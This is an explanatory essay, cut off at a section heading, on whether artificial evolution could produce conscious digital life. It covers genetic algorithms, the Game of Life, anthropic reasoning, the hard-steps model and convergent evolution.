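# Would Long-Running Artificial Evolution Produce Conscious Life, and Can It Be Sped Up?

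## What is artificial evolution, and what would count as its producing conscious life?

Artificial evolution is the use of heritable variation and selection, under conditions that people set up, to change a population over many generations. The population usually consists of programs or simulated creatures inside a computer, but it can also consist of circuit designs or robots. Engineers use artificial evolution to search for good designs. Researchers in artificial life, the field that studies life by trying to build it, use it to learn how evolution works. On Earth, evolution led without any designer from single cells to animals that think and feel, and a few mathematicians and roboticists have expected that evolution inside a computer would do the same, given enough room and time. Their expectation combines claims about evolution, which anyone can test by running programs, with claims about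 conscious experience, which are much harder to test.

### Variation, heredity and selection

Evolution by natural selection needs individuals that differ (variation), offspring that resemble their parents (heredity), and differences that affect how many offspring an individual leaves (selection). In a toy example, the population is four strings of eight binary digits, and each string's score is the number of 1s it contains. In every generation, the two highest-scoring strings leave two copies each, and the other two leave none. Copying occasionally flips a digit.

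| Generation | Strings (score) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10010110 (4), 01100001 (3), 01001000 (2), 00100001 (2) | 2.75 |
| 2 | 10110110 (5), 10010110 (4), 01100001 (3), 01100000 (2) | 3.5 |
| 3 | 10110111 (6), 10110110 (5), 11010110 (5), 10010010 (3) | 4.75 |

In the second generation, one copy of 10010110 has an error in its third digit, which happens to raise its score to 5. One copy of 01100001 has lost its final 1. By the third generation, every string descends from 10010110. The average score rises even though two of the five copying errors lower a string's score.

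The improvement stops if any of the ingredients is removed. Without copying errors, the population turns into four copies of 10010110 and stays at a score of 4. If chance alone picks the parents, the average wanders around 4, because about half of all random digits are 1s. If each generation consists of fresh random strings instead of copies, a string of eight 1s will still turn up about once in 256 tries, but later strings won't build on near misses. That hardly matters with eight digits, but with 100 it would take about 10^30 random tries to get all 1s, whereas a population under selection can gain them a few at a time.

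The example may also be easier than real problems. Biologists speak of a fitness landscape, a picture of all possible genomes in which the height of each one is its reproductive success. Here the landscape is a single smooth hill, since every extra 1 raises the score. If only the complete string of eight 1s scored anything, selection could not favor any string over another until chance produced the complete one. Much of the disagreement about what a long evolution would achieve is about the shape of the landscape that leads to minds.

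### Breeding for a goal, and worlds without one

The toy case is a very simple genetic algorithm. Mitchell (1995), in *Genetic Algorithms*, defines these as programs that mimic biological evolution to solve problems and to model evolving systems. The designer writes a fitness function, a rule that scores the organisms and determines which of them reproduce. Most genetic algorithms also mate the parents, joining part of one parent's string to part of the other's.

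Taubes recounts in *Evolving A Conscious Machine* how Adrian Thompson, a computer scientist at the University of Sussex, used a genetic algorithm to try to evolve an electronic circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. Thompson started with 50 random strings of 1,800 binary digits, each of which set the wiring of 100 cells on a reconfigurable chip. He loaded each string's wiring onto the chip, fed in five bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the difference between the chip's average outputs for the two tones. Strings with higher scores were more likely to become parents, and the best string passed unchanged into the next generation. After 5,000 generations and two weeks of computer time, the chip could tell the tones apart. The search took about 250,000 tests, though there were some 10^542 possible strings.

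The circuit needed no more than 32 of the 100 cells, and some of those had no direct connection to the main circuit. Thompson thought it most likely that neighbouring cells were affecting each other electromagnetically, which chip designers normally try to prevent. The fitness function gave no credit for working under other conditions, and the evolved circuits stopped working when the temperature changed by a few degrees or when they were moved to another chip of the same model.

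Taubes compares genetic algorithms to animal husbandry, because the person running one knows in advance what the end product should do. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to evolve a conscious organism, because nobody can write a fitness function that scores consciousness without an agreed measure of it. At best, a designer could score some behaviour and hope that consciousness accompanies it.

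The alternative is a world of self-replicators with no fitness function. Organisms copy themselves and compete for space or processor time, and those that leave more copies become more common. Tierra, a system by the ecologist Thomas Ray, is a well-known example. In a more recent experiment, programs interacted at random with no goal and no reward for survival or copying. Self-replicating programs that nobody had designed appeared in about 40% of runs, according to IFLScience's *Spontaneously Self-Replicating Programs Emerge In Digital Primordial Soup*, though later interactions sometimes destroyed them.

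Replicator worlds are closer to natural evolution, and they don't require anyone to measure the trait they hope to produce. But nobody selects for that trait either. A short program that copies itself quickly may do as well as an elaborate one, in which case nothing pushes the population towards intelligence. The two methods overlap somewhat, because the builder of a replicator world still chooses its physics, which affects which organisms do well.

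### Where the expectation came from

In the 1940s and 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann set out to prove that a machine could build a copy of itself. He used a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change state at the same time according to fixed rules. He proved that a configuration of about 200,000 cells, each with 29 possible states, would reproduce itself.

The boldest prediction about evolution in such a grid concerns the Game of Life. The mathematician John Horton Conway invented it, and *The Game of Life, Part I* (Gardner, 1970) made it famous. Each cell is live or empty and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives to the next step if it has two or three live neighbours, and otherwise it dies. An empty cell becomes live if it has exactly three live neighbours. Nothing is random after the starting pattern is set.

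These rules don't include organisms or genes, but they allow complex behaviour. One five-cell pattern, the glider, reappears every four steps one cell further along a diagonal. Conway and Bill Gosper, a programmer at MIT, independently showed that streams of gliders can carry out any calculation that a digital computer can. Conway also stated, without publishing a proof, that Life permits machines that copy themselves.

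Conway took the speculation further in the second volume of *Winning Ways* (1982), written with Elwyn Berlekamp and Richard Guy, and Gardner reports his reasoning in a later chapter on the game. In a large enough random field, some self-replicating patterns would arise by chance, and those best adapted to their surroundings would last longer. Collisions with other objects would change them, usually for the worse but occasionally to their advantage. Given enough time, Conway thought it probable that "intelligent self-reproducing animals" would appear and inhabit parts of the field. Gardner would have preferred the word "possible" to "probable".

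A rough calculation suggests that Gardner's caution was reasonable. A particular pattern of n cells has a 1 in 2^n chance of appearing at any given place in a random field, so finding it should take a search of about 2^n places. For a pattern as large as von Neumann's, 200,000 cells, that is about 10^60,000 places, while the observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms. Conway's claim therefore depends heavily on the field being "large enough", though the calculation doesn't estimate the size needed, since the smallest replicator in Life may be far smaller than von Neumann's, many different patterns might serve, and gliders might assemble one in stages.

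Self-replicators exist in Life. Andrew Wade, a computer gamer, posted one online in 2010, according to Physics Today's *Gamer creates self-replicating mathematical organism* (2010). But Wade designed the pattern, so its existence doesn't show whether one would arise unaided and then evolve. Opinions on that differ and are mostly guesses. One contributor to an online discussion, *Brief question about Conway's Game of Life and AI*, suggests that a large random board might settle into a barren state, and that debris from the rest of the board might destroy any replicator. Gosper reportedly expected evolving replicators to dominate large random fields in the long run, but this comes from a commenter's memory of a conversation, posted on mmcirvin's blog (2011).

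Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford University, reasoned from natural history instead. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he argued that large brains evolved independently in vertebrates and in molluscs such as octopuses and squid. He thought that anything that evolved naturally cannot be impossibly difficult to design, so these cases "should give us great confidence" that engineers can produce intelligence too. He compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it.

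*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), an unsigned note from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objects that there was "no guarantee" that the ideas of the time would yield human-level intelligence, even with a billion times the processing power. It adds that evolution cannot reach some possible designs. The second point matters more here, because Moravec reasons from what evolution has built to what engineers can build, which leaves open whether a fresh run of evolution would build a mind again. The comparison with flight doesn't help with that question, since people designed the first aeroplane rather than evolving it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, later separated the two ideas, with one version of the argument for engineering in general and another for genetic algorithms on fast computers.

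Moravec later described robotics as evolution repeated at high speed. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) compares the memory of large computers since about 1940 with the number of neurons in the largest nervous systems since the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago. Computer memory grew about as much each decade as nervous systems did each hundred million years, or about ten million times faster. But this compares bits of memory with neurons, and the computers improved because engineers redesigned them, so it doesn't measure how fast selection among programs could produce a mind.

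Artificial life became an organised field in September 1987, when 160 researchers met at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Langton, the computer scientist who named the field, reports that the work shown there included computer programs that used Darwinian evolution to produce ecosystems of mutually adapted organisms. In 2000, *Open Problems in Artificial Life*, by Bedau, McCaskill and colleagues, published the field's list of fourteen grand challenges. The sixth is to determine what is inevitable in open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new kinds of organism. The eleventh is to demonstrate the emergence of intelligence and mind in an artificial living system. The paper classes the last four problems, including this one, as more speculative than the first ten. Specialists at the time therefore considered the evolution of a digital mind a goal worth stating, but did not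 know whether it was inevitable.

### Life, intelligence and consciousness

Bedau and colleagues also acknowledge that their list leaves out the nature of life itself. Biologists have no agreed definition of life. According to Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create ‘Artificial Life’ Evolve, Too?*, defining it is difficult because all known life is of a single kind, so nobody can tell which of its features are essential. In 1994, a NASA committee proposed an influential definition of life as a "self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution", as worded in Girish's *To Live Or Not To Live* (2021).

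The word "chemical", read strictly, rules out living things inside a computer. People who take digital life seriously drop that word and keep the rest of the definition, so a living thing must maintain itself and belong to a population that reproduces, varies and evolves. For Bedau and colleagues, self-replicating programs that appear in a computer's memory still fall short of the transition to life unless the programs' own activity creates and sustains their internal organisation and boundaries. The philosopher Carol Cleland worries in Scientific American that a definition abstract enough to cover software may also include things that are plainly not alive.

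Intelligence is the ability to solve many kinds of problems, so an observer can test for it by looking only at what an organism can do. An organism is conscious if it has experiences, meaning there is something it is like to be that organism. For example, an organism is conscious if an injury hurts it as well as making it pull away. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness to distinguish it from other senses of the word, such as being awake.

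Something can meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. A bacterium is alive, but it solves few problems and most people assume that it feels nothing. A computer program can solve a wide range of problems without reproducing or maintaining itself. A newborn baby in pain is conscious but can do very little about it. We can also imagine a digital creature that forages, hides and outwits its rivals without experiencing anything, or a machine that suffers but is neither intelligent nor alive. Imagining such cases doesn't prove that they could all exist. Perhaps anything intelligent enough must be conscious, but we would have to discover that about the world, because it doesn't follow from the definitions.

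The three also differ in how easy they are to detect. Bedau and colleagues rank flexible, adaptive behaviour as the easiest aspect of mind to recognise, followed by internal states that mean something to the organism and guide its behaviour through that meaning. They rank consciousness as the hardest and expect early progress to come in other areas.

Inman Harvey, a colleague of Thompson's at Sussex, thinks evolution might change how people judge whether a machine is conscious. In the conversation that Taubes records, he argues that people deny consciousness to ordinary machines partly because engineers can analyse every part of them. An evolved robot might be as hard to analyse as a brain, and people would then find it easier to regard the robot as conscious. Thompson refused to draw any such conclusion from his own work, and he seems right to be careful. Harvey's argument is about what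 people would believe about a robot, not what the robot feels. Thompson's tone-detecting circuit was thoroughly mysterious, but there was little reason to think it had experiences.

A clear success would therefore require a population of digital organisms that sustain themselves and evolve. Some of them would have to solve many kinds of problems that no designer had prepared them for, and those same organisms would have to have experiences. Most artificial life experiments provide evidence only about self-sustaining evolution and problem solving.

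### The argument in five premises

Put together, the case for expecting conscious life from a long artificial evolution runs as follows:

1. A long run of artificial evolution keeps yielding more complex organisms.
2. Some of those organisms will be intelligent.
3. The intelligent ones will be conscious.
4. Existing inside a computer is no bar to consciousness.
5. People can obtain the time and computation needed, or can cut the amount by clever design.

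In his remark, Conway covers the first two premises but says nothing about experience. Moravec's argument is about intelligence and engineering, so it is mainly relevant to the second and fifth premises. Neither Conway nor Moravec defends the third or fourth, although "conscious life" depends on both.

An argument of this form can be weak even when each step looks fairly safe. If each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third. But the conclusion could still be true if some of the premises were false. Consciousness might arise in simple organisms that are not intelligent, in which case the second and third premises are unnecessary. Doubt about the fourth premise is more damaging, because if nothing inside a computer can have experiences, no amount of further evolution there will produce conscious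 life.

People who argue about these premises often mean different things by them. An outcome is possible if at least one course of events would lead to it, likely if most runs of a stated size and length would reach it, and guaranteed if every run would reach it given enough time. Conway's "probable" is therefore a stronger claim than Gardner's "possible", and evidence that an outcome is possible may do little to show that it is probable.

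A long enough run of artificial evolution is almost certain to produce a conscious organism if the chance of one appearing stays the same, but not necessarily if that chance shrinks over time. Suppose a conscious organism has the same small chance p of appearing in every million generations, whatever happened before. The chance that at least one has appeared after n such periods is then 1 − (1 − p)^n, which approaches certainty as n grows, however small p is. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves with every period, the total never reaches 20%, even if the run goes on forever.

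The shortcut can fail badly in the Game of Life. A finite board of N cells has only 2^N possible arrangements, and each has exactly one successor, so the board must eventually return to an earlier arrangement. From then on it repeats the same cycle forever, and any animal that has not yet appeared never will. An infinite random board, by contrast, contains every finite pattern with probability one. If any Life pattern amounts to an intelligent animal, such animals are therefore present from the first step, and evolution did not produce them.

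The weakest claim, that evolution can produce conscious animals, is settled for physical organisms because it has happened on Earth. This single case is consistent with minds evolving on almost every planet with life, or with Earth having been extraordinarily lucky.

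## Does the evolution of minds on Earth show that evolution tends to produce them?

Moravec's inference from natural history to artificial minds is easier to examine once its premises are explicit, and Shulman and Bostrom write them out. Their version for genetic algorithms runs roughly like this:

1. Human intelligence is a product of evolution.
2. The fact that it evolved shows that evolving it is "non-hard".
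3. People will before long have computers fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, as much selection as our ancestors went through.
4. So people will before long be able to evolve systems with human-level intelligence.

The general engineering version replaces the third premise with the claim that engineers should not find it extremely difficult to build what was not hard to evolve. Nobody in this debate disputes the first premise. The original third premise depends on computing power, and Shulman and Bostrom find that the available power falls far short of what is needed. Both versions need the second premise.

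Shulman and Bostrom define "non-hard" by contrasting two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to brains like ours, and most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only one in 10^1000 planets with life develops human-level intelligence. A simulation of a single planet would probably succeed in the first scenario but have almost no chance in the second.

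Scientists sometimes assume the optimistic scenario. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) assumes that evolution "will eventually lead to an intelligent industrial being", about 4 billion years after life begins. It took roughly that long on Earth, the only planet where we know it has happened.

### What our existence can and cannot show

It is hard to generalise from Earth because intelligent beings would find that evolution had produced them whether intelligence was common in the universe or arose on only one planet in 10^1000. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds with observers in them are ever observed. It also applies to consciousness, since anyone who wonders how minds evolved must already be conscious.

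This bias doesn't affect most traits. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would not expect to see it on Earth, so its presence is decent evidence that it isn't. But we would see intelligence on our own planet however hard it was to evolve.

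How much, if anything, our existence shows about whether evolution tends to produce minds depends on a dispute in probability theory. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10, if it lands heads, or a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1000, if it lands tails. You are one of these people and know the set-up. You find that your room number is 10 or lower, and are asked how the coin landed.

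Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, a group such as "humans" or "intelligent beings". Before you learn your room number, you should think heads and tails equally likely, because people in your position exist either way. If you then learn that you are in one of rooms 1 to 10, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only 1% of people are after tails. The probability of heads is then 100/101.

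Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so your existence favours tails by 100 to 1. Learning that your room number is low then favours heads by 100 to 1, and the two factors cancel.

| | Probability of heads under SSA alone | Probability of heads with SIA added |
|---|---|---|
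| Before you learn your room number | 1/2 | 1/101 |
| After you learn it is 10 or lower | 100/101 | 1/2 |

SSA and SIA disagree about evolution in the same way. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, everyone in the class finds that intelligence evolved on their planet, whether it was hard or not, so our existence doesn't change the odds between the two scenarios. SIA multiplies the odds in favor of Non-hard Intelligence by 10^1000, because that scenario leads to that many times more planets with observers like us. Even if biologists had evidence that made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, SIA would still favor Non-hard Intelligence by 10^976 to 1.

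SIA would therefore let us keep the second premise, but it would settle a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. It has the same problem in cosmology, where anyone who gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must, under SIA, become certain of it. Philosophers call this kind of result the presumptuous philosopher problem. Shulman and Bostrom note that some defenders of SIA accept such consequences. They also point out that SIA doesn't favour the view that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, since we live on an old planet in a galaxy that looks empty. Observers in our exact situation would be most common if intelligence evolved fairly reliably but took several billion years.

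The dispute is still open. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes a rule under which our existence is much weaker evidence. Suppose the universe has N suitable planets, each with a probability q of producing conscious observers. Under this rule, our existence supports a value of q in proportion to 1 − (1 − q)^N, the probability that at least one planet produces observers. With a million planets, this probability is practically 1 whether q is one in a thousand or nine in ten, so our existence doesn't help us choose between those values. The probability approaches zero only when q is well below one in a million.

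This would rule out odds of one in 10^1000 if the universe were no larger than the part we can see, which has only about 10^80 atoms and far fewer planets. In a vastly larger universe, such odds would be possible again. Much milder odds, such as one in 10^15, could still be possible even if the universe were no larger than what we see. But someone with the resources to simulate only one planet would almost certainly fail at either odds.

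Unless SIA is correct, then, the second premise needs support from details of Earth's history that our existence does not guarantee. Biologists have two main kinds, the date we appeared and the abilities of animals that are not our ancestors.

### Carter's hard steps

If intelligence had appeared earlier on Earth, that would have been much stronger evidence that evolution tends to produce it. Shulman observes that its appearance in the first 1% of the time that Earth can support life would have been likely if intelligence evolves very easily and very unlikely if it doesn't. Intelligence actually took about 4.5 billion years to appear, and perhaps another billion or so remain before the brightening Sun makes Earth uninhabitable.

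The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that this lateness is a sign that our evolution was improbable. He noticed that evolution took about half the Sun's lifetime, which he put at 10 billion years, to produce us. It is odd that the two times are so close, because one depends on biology and the other on the physics of stars. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) shows how rarely unrelated timescales match by comparing the half-lives of about 3,000 radioactive nuclides with the time Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Only 38 of the half-lives, or 1.3%, are within a factor of ten of one year.

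So Carter reasoned that the typical time needed to evolve intelligent observers is probably either much shorter or much longer than the Sun's lifetime. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a far younger Earth. If it is much longer, most planets never produce observers before their star dies, and the few that do usually have little time to spare. The second case fits what we see, so Carter concluded that our evolution was unlikely.

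He attributed the unlikeliness to a few hard steps, meaning evolutionary steps that take longer on average than a planet stays habitable. If a hard step has a small, constant chance λ of happening in each billion years, the probability that it has happened after t billion years is about λt. If two such steps must happen in order, the probability that both have happened is about λ₁λ₂t²/2. For n steps, the probability is about λ₁λ₂…λₙtⁿ/n!, which grows as tⁿ.

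Among planets that finish before their habitable period T runs out, the share that finish by some earlier time t is (t/T)ⁿ. The λs cancel in this ratio, so the date of our arrival is evidence about how many hard steps there were, but not about how hard they were.

| Number of hard steps | Share of successful planets finished halfway through the habitable period | Share finished four fifths of the way through |
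|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% |
| 4 | 6% | 41% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 21% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1% |

Carter believed that humans had arrived about halfway through Earth's habitable period, so he allowed only one or two hard steps. Later climate models reduced the estimate of how long Earth will stay habitable, and he accepted in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) that the number of hard steps might have to be higher. In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, Hanson (1998) assumed that Earth has 1.1 billion habitable years left, which means that about four fifths of its habitable period has passed. He found that with seven hard steps, only 21% of planets that evolve intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did (0.8^7 ≈ 0.21).

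A 21% probability is not low enough to rule out seven steps, and the timing doesn't distinguish well between small numbers of steps. Under the same formula, an arrival very close to the four-fifths mark is about twice as probable with four or five hard steps as with one. Watson's (2008) best guess is four, while Shulman gives a range of zero to seven. Under this model, the timing is much stronger evidence against large numbers, since a history with a hundred hard steps would almost never leave a fifth of the time unused.

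The fossil record can't easily show which steps were hard. In *The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with a person who has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error. The locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. About one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and Hanson asks how long each lock took in those that succeed.

| Lock | Usual average time (hours) | Average time in successful attempts (hours) |
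|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.24 |

The fifth lock is ten times as hard as the fourth, but in successful attempts both take the same average time, because anyone who spent longer on either ran out of time. The average time left over at the end is also 0.24 hours. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an expected time of a million years would take the same average time in successful attempts. If our ancestors passed through hard steps, we should expect those steps to be spread fairly evenly over Earth's history, with a gap of similar length between now and the end of habitability. We could not tell from the dates how hard each step was.

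The early appearance of life is weak evidence that life starts easily, for the same reason. Fossils and chemical traces suggest that life began within roughly the first half billion years of Earth's history, but observers can only see a start that came before their own time. Brewer and colleagues discuss a formula that corrects for this. If life started 0.5 billion years into a history of 4.5 billion, the best-fitting rate is two starts per billion years, but that rate makes the observed date only about 3.3 times as probable as a rate close to zero does. *Earth as a Closed Life-Support System* (2026) also warns against treating the early date as a measurement of how fast life arises.

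Hard-step reasoning offers some reassurance to people who want to evolve minds. Hard steps tend to lie hundreds of millions of years apart, so few of them can be recent. Hanson concludes that our ancestors passed through at most one in the last hundred million years, and Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that there was at most one since our lineage split from that of chimpanzees, about 6 million years ago. Our ancestors therefore cannot have got through hundreds of improbable improvements in a row by luck. The reassurance is limited, though, because that one step could have been arbitrarily improbable.

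The model also assumes that a completed step stays completed. Catastrophes can wipe out the organisms that carry an innovation, and Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall extend the model to allow for this in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. Dead ends are a more serious problem for a simulation. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but that the first design takes over the available niches and usually can't develop into anything like a human brain. Few planets would then produce intelligence, but evolution on those that did would have the same timing as on Earth. So even if there are few hard steps, most runs could get permanently stuck.

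### Were there any hard steps?

Carter dismissed the possibility that intelligence evolves quickly because he could not think of anything that would have delayed it. In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose a geological reason for the delay. They suggest that there may have been no hard steps, and that each major innovation had to wait until the planet's surface became fit for it.

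Oxygen is their main example. From the altitude of the highest permanent settlements, researchers estimate that people need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live somewhere long-term. Oxygen did not stay reliably above that level until about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through Earth's history so far. Complex cells and animals need much less oxygen, but the atmosphere had almost none for the first 52% of that history. On this view, we arrived late because Earth could not support creatures like us for most of its history.

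Mills and colleagues also question the main reason for thinking that particular steps were improbable, which is that each seems to have happened only once. The usual candidates are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex (eukaryotic) cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. An innovation can look unique for reasons that have nothing to do with difficulty:

- **Other cases died out.** Plants and algae descend from a cell that took in a photosynthetic bacterium over a billion years ago, and biologists long regarded this event as unique. Then they found that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of it are known. Had they lived and vanished a billion years earlier, we would probably never have found out.
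- **The first case blocked the rest.** The first organisms with an innovation may fill the niche so well that later attempts can't compete. They may also destroy the conditions that made it possible. Life itself began without oxygen, and photosynthetic organisms later filled the air with it.

The proposal by Mills and colleagues makes Carter's conclusion much less secure, but it doesn't establish the opposite one. They say that they have not falsified the hard-steps model, and that a suitable environment explains why an innovation didn't come earlier, not how it came about. The timing of the rise in oxygen also depended on evolution, because bacteria had to evolve the photosynthesis that produced the oxygen. If either that step or the later rise in oxygen was a lucky event, then luck still determined when the innovations that needed oxygen could appear. They cite models in which the rise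 was only a matter of time once photosynthesis existed. They also suggest testing the hard-steps model by observing older Earth-like planets, where oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common if the model is wrong.

Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* that two steps, the genetic code and symbolic language, were hard for structural reasons, regardless of the environment. These are close to the pair that Carter first suggested. Both involve a code that is useless without something to interpret it. The molecules that read genes are themselves built from instructions in genes, so the code and its reader had to become established together. Similarly, a word is of little use until others share the rules for understanding it. Prokopenko and colleagues use game theory to conjecture that populations may be able to reach such a system only along a narrow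 path, and that small errors push them off it. Their conjecture gives a reason to expect difficulty at both steps, but no estimate of how likely evolution is to get past them.

These obstacles would be different in a simulation, because its designer sets the environment. If Mills and colleagues are right, much of the 4 billion years was spent waiting for suitable conditions, and a designer could skip the wait by providing them from the start. But the right conditions for digital organisms are less obvious. They don't breathe, so the designer would have to work out what oxygen did for animals, such as supplying enough energy for large and active bodies, and provide an equivalent. The conditions that suit late organisms may also prevent early ones from arising, so a designer might need to change the environment in stages, as life and geology did on Earth.

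Designers can avoid the genetic-code bottleneck because a computer running self-replicating programs already has a set of instructions and a processor that carries them out. Language could still be an obstacle to evolving human-level intelligence, though possibly not to evolving a mind like a crow's.

If hard steps do exist, a designer can save progress between them, which a planet cannot do. Suppose evolution must pass through five steps, each with a 1% chance of occurring in a run of a certain length. The chance of all five occurring in five successive runs is 1 in 10 billion. A designer who saved a copy after each success and restarted from it would need about 500 runs on average. But this works only if the designer can recognise a step when it happens, and nobody is sure which steps on Earth were the crucial ones.

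### Clever animals outside the human line

Our existence guarantees that intelligence evolved among our ancestors, but not that octopuses can use tools. Shulman and Bostrom therefore treat convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same trait independently, as evidence largely unaffected by the selection effect. They use echolocation as an example. If we start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers or on all of them, finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

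The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, along with good memories, visual signalling and tool use. Crows and ravens belong to the corvid family, whose last common ancestor with humans lived about 300 million years ago. A captive crow named Betty, without any training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in mirrors.

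These animals make it hard to believe that complex learning and tool use are extremely unlikely to evolve once worm-like animals with nervous systems exist. If the odds were one in 10^1000, we might have expected to find these abilities in our own lineage, but not in several others on the same planet. Mills and colleagues add that researchers who compared many species found no higher human mental ability without a precursor in some other animal. This supports the second premise more than any other evidence from Earth's history.

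Intelligence in separate lineages, such as octopuses and crows, is limited evidence that evolution tends to produce minds, because these lineages share inherited features. They all inherited neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom count nervous systems among the features that evolved only once, so neurons may have been arbitrarily hard to evolve. They may also share less visible advantages. Eyes evolved separately in many lineages, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, which the common ancestor already had. An obscure feature of the ancestral worm could have made large brains possible in a similar way, in which case octopuses and crows both depended on the same piece of luck.

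Hanson notes that brains have grown relative to bodies in both birds and mammals since the mass extinction 65 million years ago. He argues that if these large brains required a hard step, it must have happened at least 300 million years ago, before the two groups separated. If crows reason with circuits that birds evolved for themselves, at least two designs work, and a fresh run of evolution could succeed in more than one way. If crows and apes rely on the same inherited circuits, the two groups should count as little more than one success. In either case, brains may have grown in both groups partly by accident, because the extinction removed the dinosaurs that had competed with them.

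Very different mechanisms can also produce similar behaviour. Shulman and Bostrom compare clever animals to chess programs, which can beat any human at chess using methods that are of little use for anything else. An octopus is far more versatile than a chess program, but it might still be impossible to extend its kind of brain to human-level reasoning. Shulman gives three possible interpretations of the evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from worm-like ancestors. Those ancestors may instead have had an unusually extensible nervous system, which we observe only because we descend from it. Or there may be a hard step between the intelligence of crows and apes and that of humans.

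Convergent evolution doesn't show how hard the last stretch to human-level intelligence was, because no other lineage has completed it. Their absence isn't good evidence that it was hard, since the first species to get there may prevent the rest from following. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool-user and are the only surviving hominins, though researchers still debate whether our species drove the Neanderthals to extinction. A species with human-level intelligence would therefore probably find itself alone at that level whether it got there easily or by extraordinary luck.

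## When evolution is run again, does it reach the same results?

We can observe only one natural run of evolution, on Earth, and the separate lineages of octopuses and crows are about as close as it comes to a repeat. In a laboratory or a computer, researchers can start many populations from the same ancestor, keep them in the same conditions, and count how many end up with a particular trait. If most of them do, a single long run has a good chance of producing that trait. If only one in a million does, producing it will take a great many runs or unusual luck.

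### Gould and Conway Morris

In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding "life's tape" to some point in the past, erasing everything that happened afterwards, and letting it run again. He predicted that any replay would follow a "radically different" path (quoted in Extinct's *Replaying Life's Tape*). If the tape restarted in the early days of the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed about 500 million years old, he thought the chance of anything like human intelligence evolving would be "vanishingly small" (quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Replaying the Tape of Life*).

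His reason was contingency, the dependence of an outcome on chance events earlier in its history. Interactions between mutations are one source of contingency. As *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains, a mutation may help an organism only if certain other mutations are already present, so later changes can depend on earlier ones. A study of heat-stressed bacteria, *Phenotypic and Genotypic Adaptation of Escherichia coli to Thermal Stress is Contingent on Genetic Background*, notes that "contingency" is used in two senses. It can mean that populations with the same starting point may end up in different places, or that the outcome may depend on the starting point.

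Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, holds nearly the opposite view. In *Evolution* (2010), he repeats his claim that "something very like a human is an evolutionary inevitability". His main evidence is convergent evolution, which he finds at every level from molecules to societies. Theropods, the dinosaurs from which birds descend, evolved flight at least twice and perhaps four times. Some single-celled organisms even have a camera-type eye.

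He also doubts that nervous systems were a fluke, though Shulman and Bostrom count them among the features that evolved only once. Sponges have no nerves, but they have many of the proteins that other animals use on the receiving side of a connection between nerve cells. Plants make acetylcholine, a chemical that nerve cells use as a signal. Sodium channels, which carry nerve impulses, evolved separately in animals, single-celled organisms and bacteria. These findings make the step to a nervous system seem smaller than it once did. But they are weaker evidence than a second, independent nervous system would be, because we still don't know how often evolution would put the available parts together.

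Gould's view implies that identical populations will diverge when evolution is run repeatedly, and that a major innovation will appear in few of them. Conway Morris's view allows the mutations and their order to vary, but he expects most runs to reach the same working solutions. Neither prediction is quantitative, and both concern hundreds of millions of years, so experiments can only test them on a much smaller scale.

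### Twelve populations of bacteria

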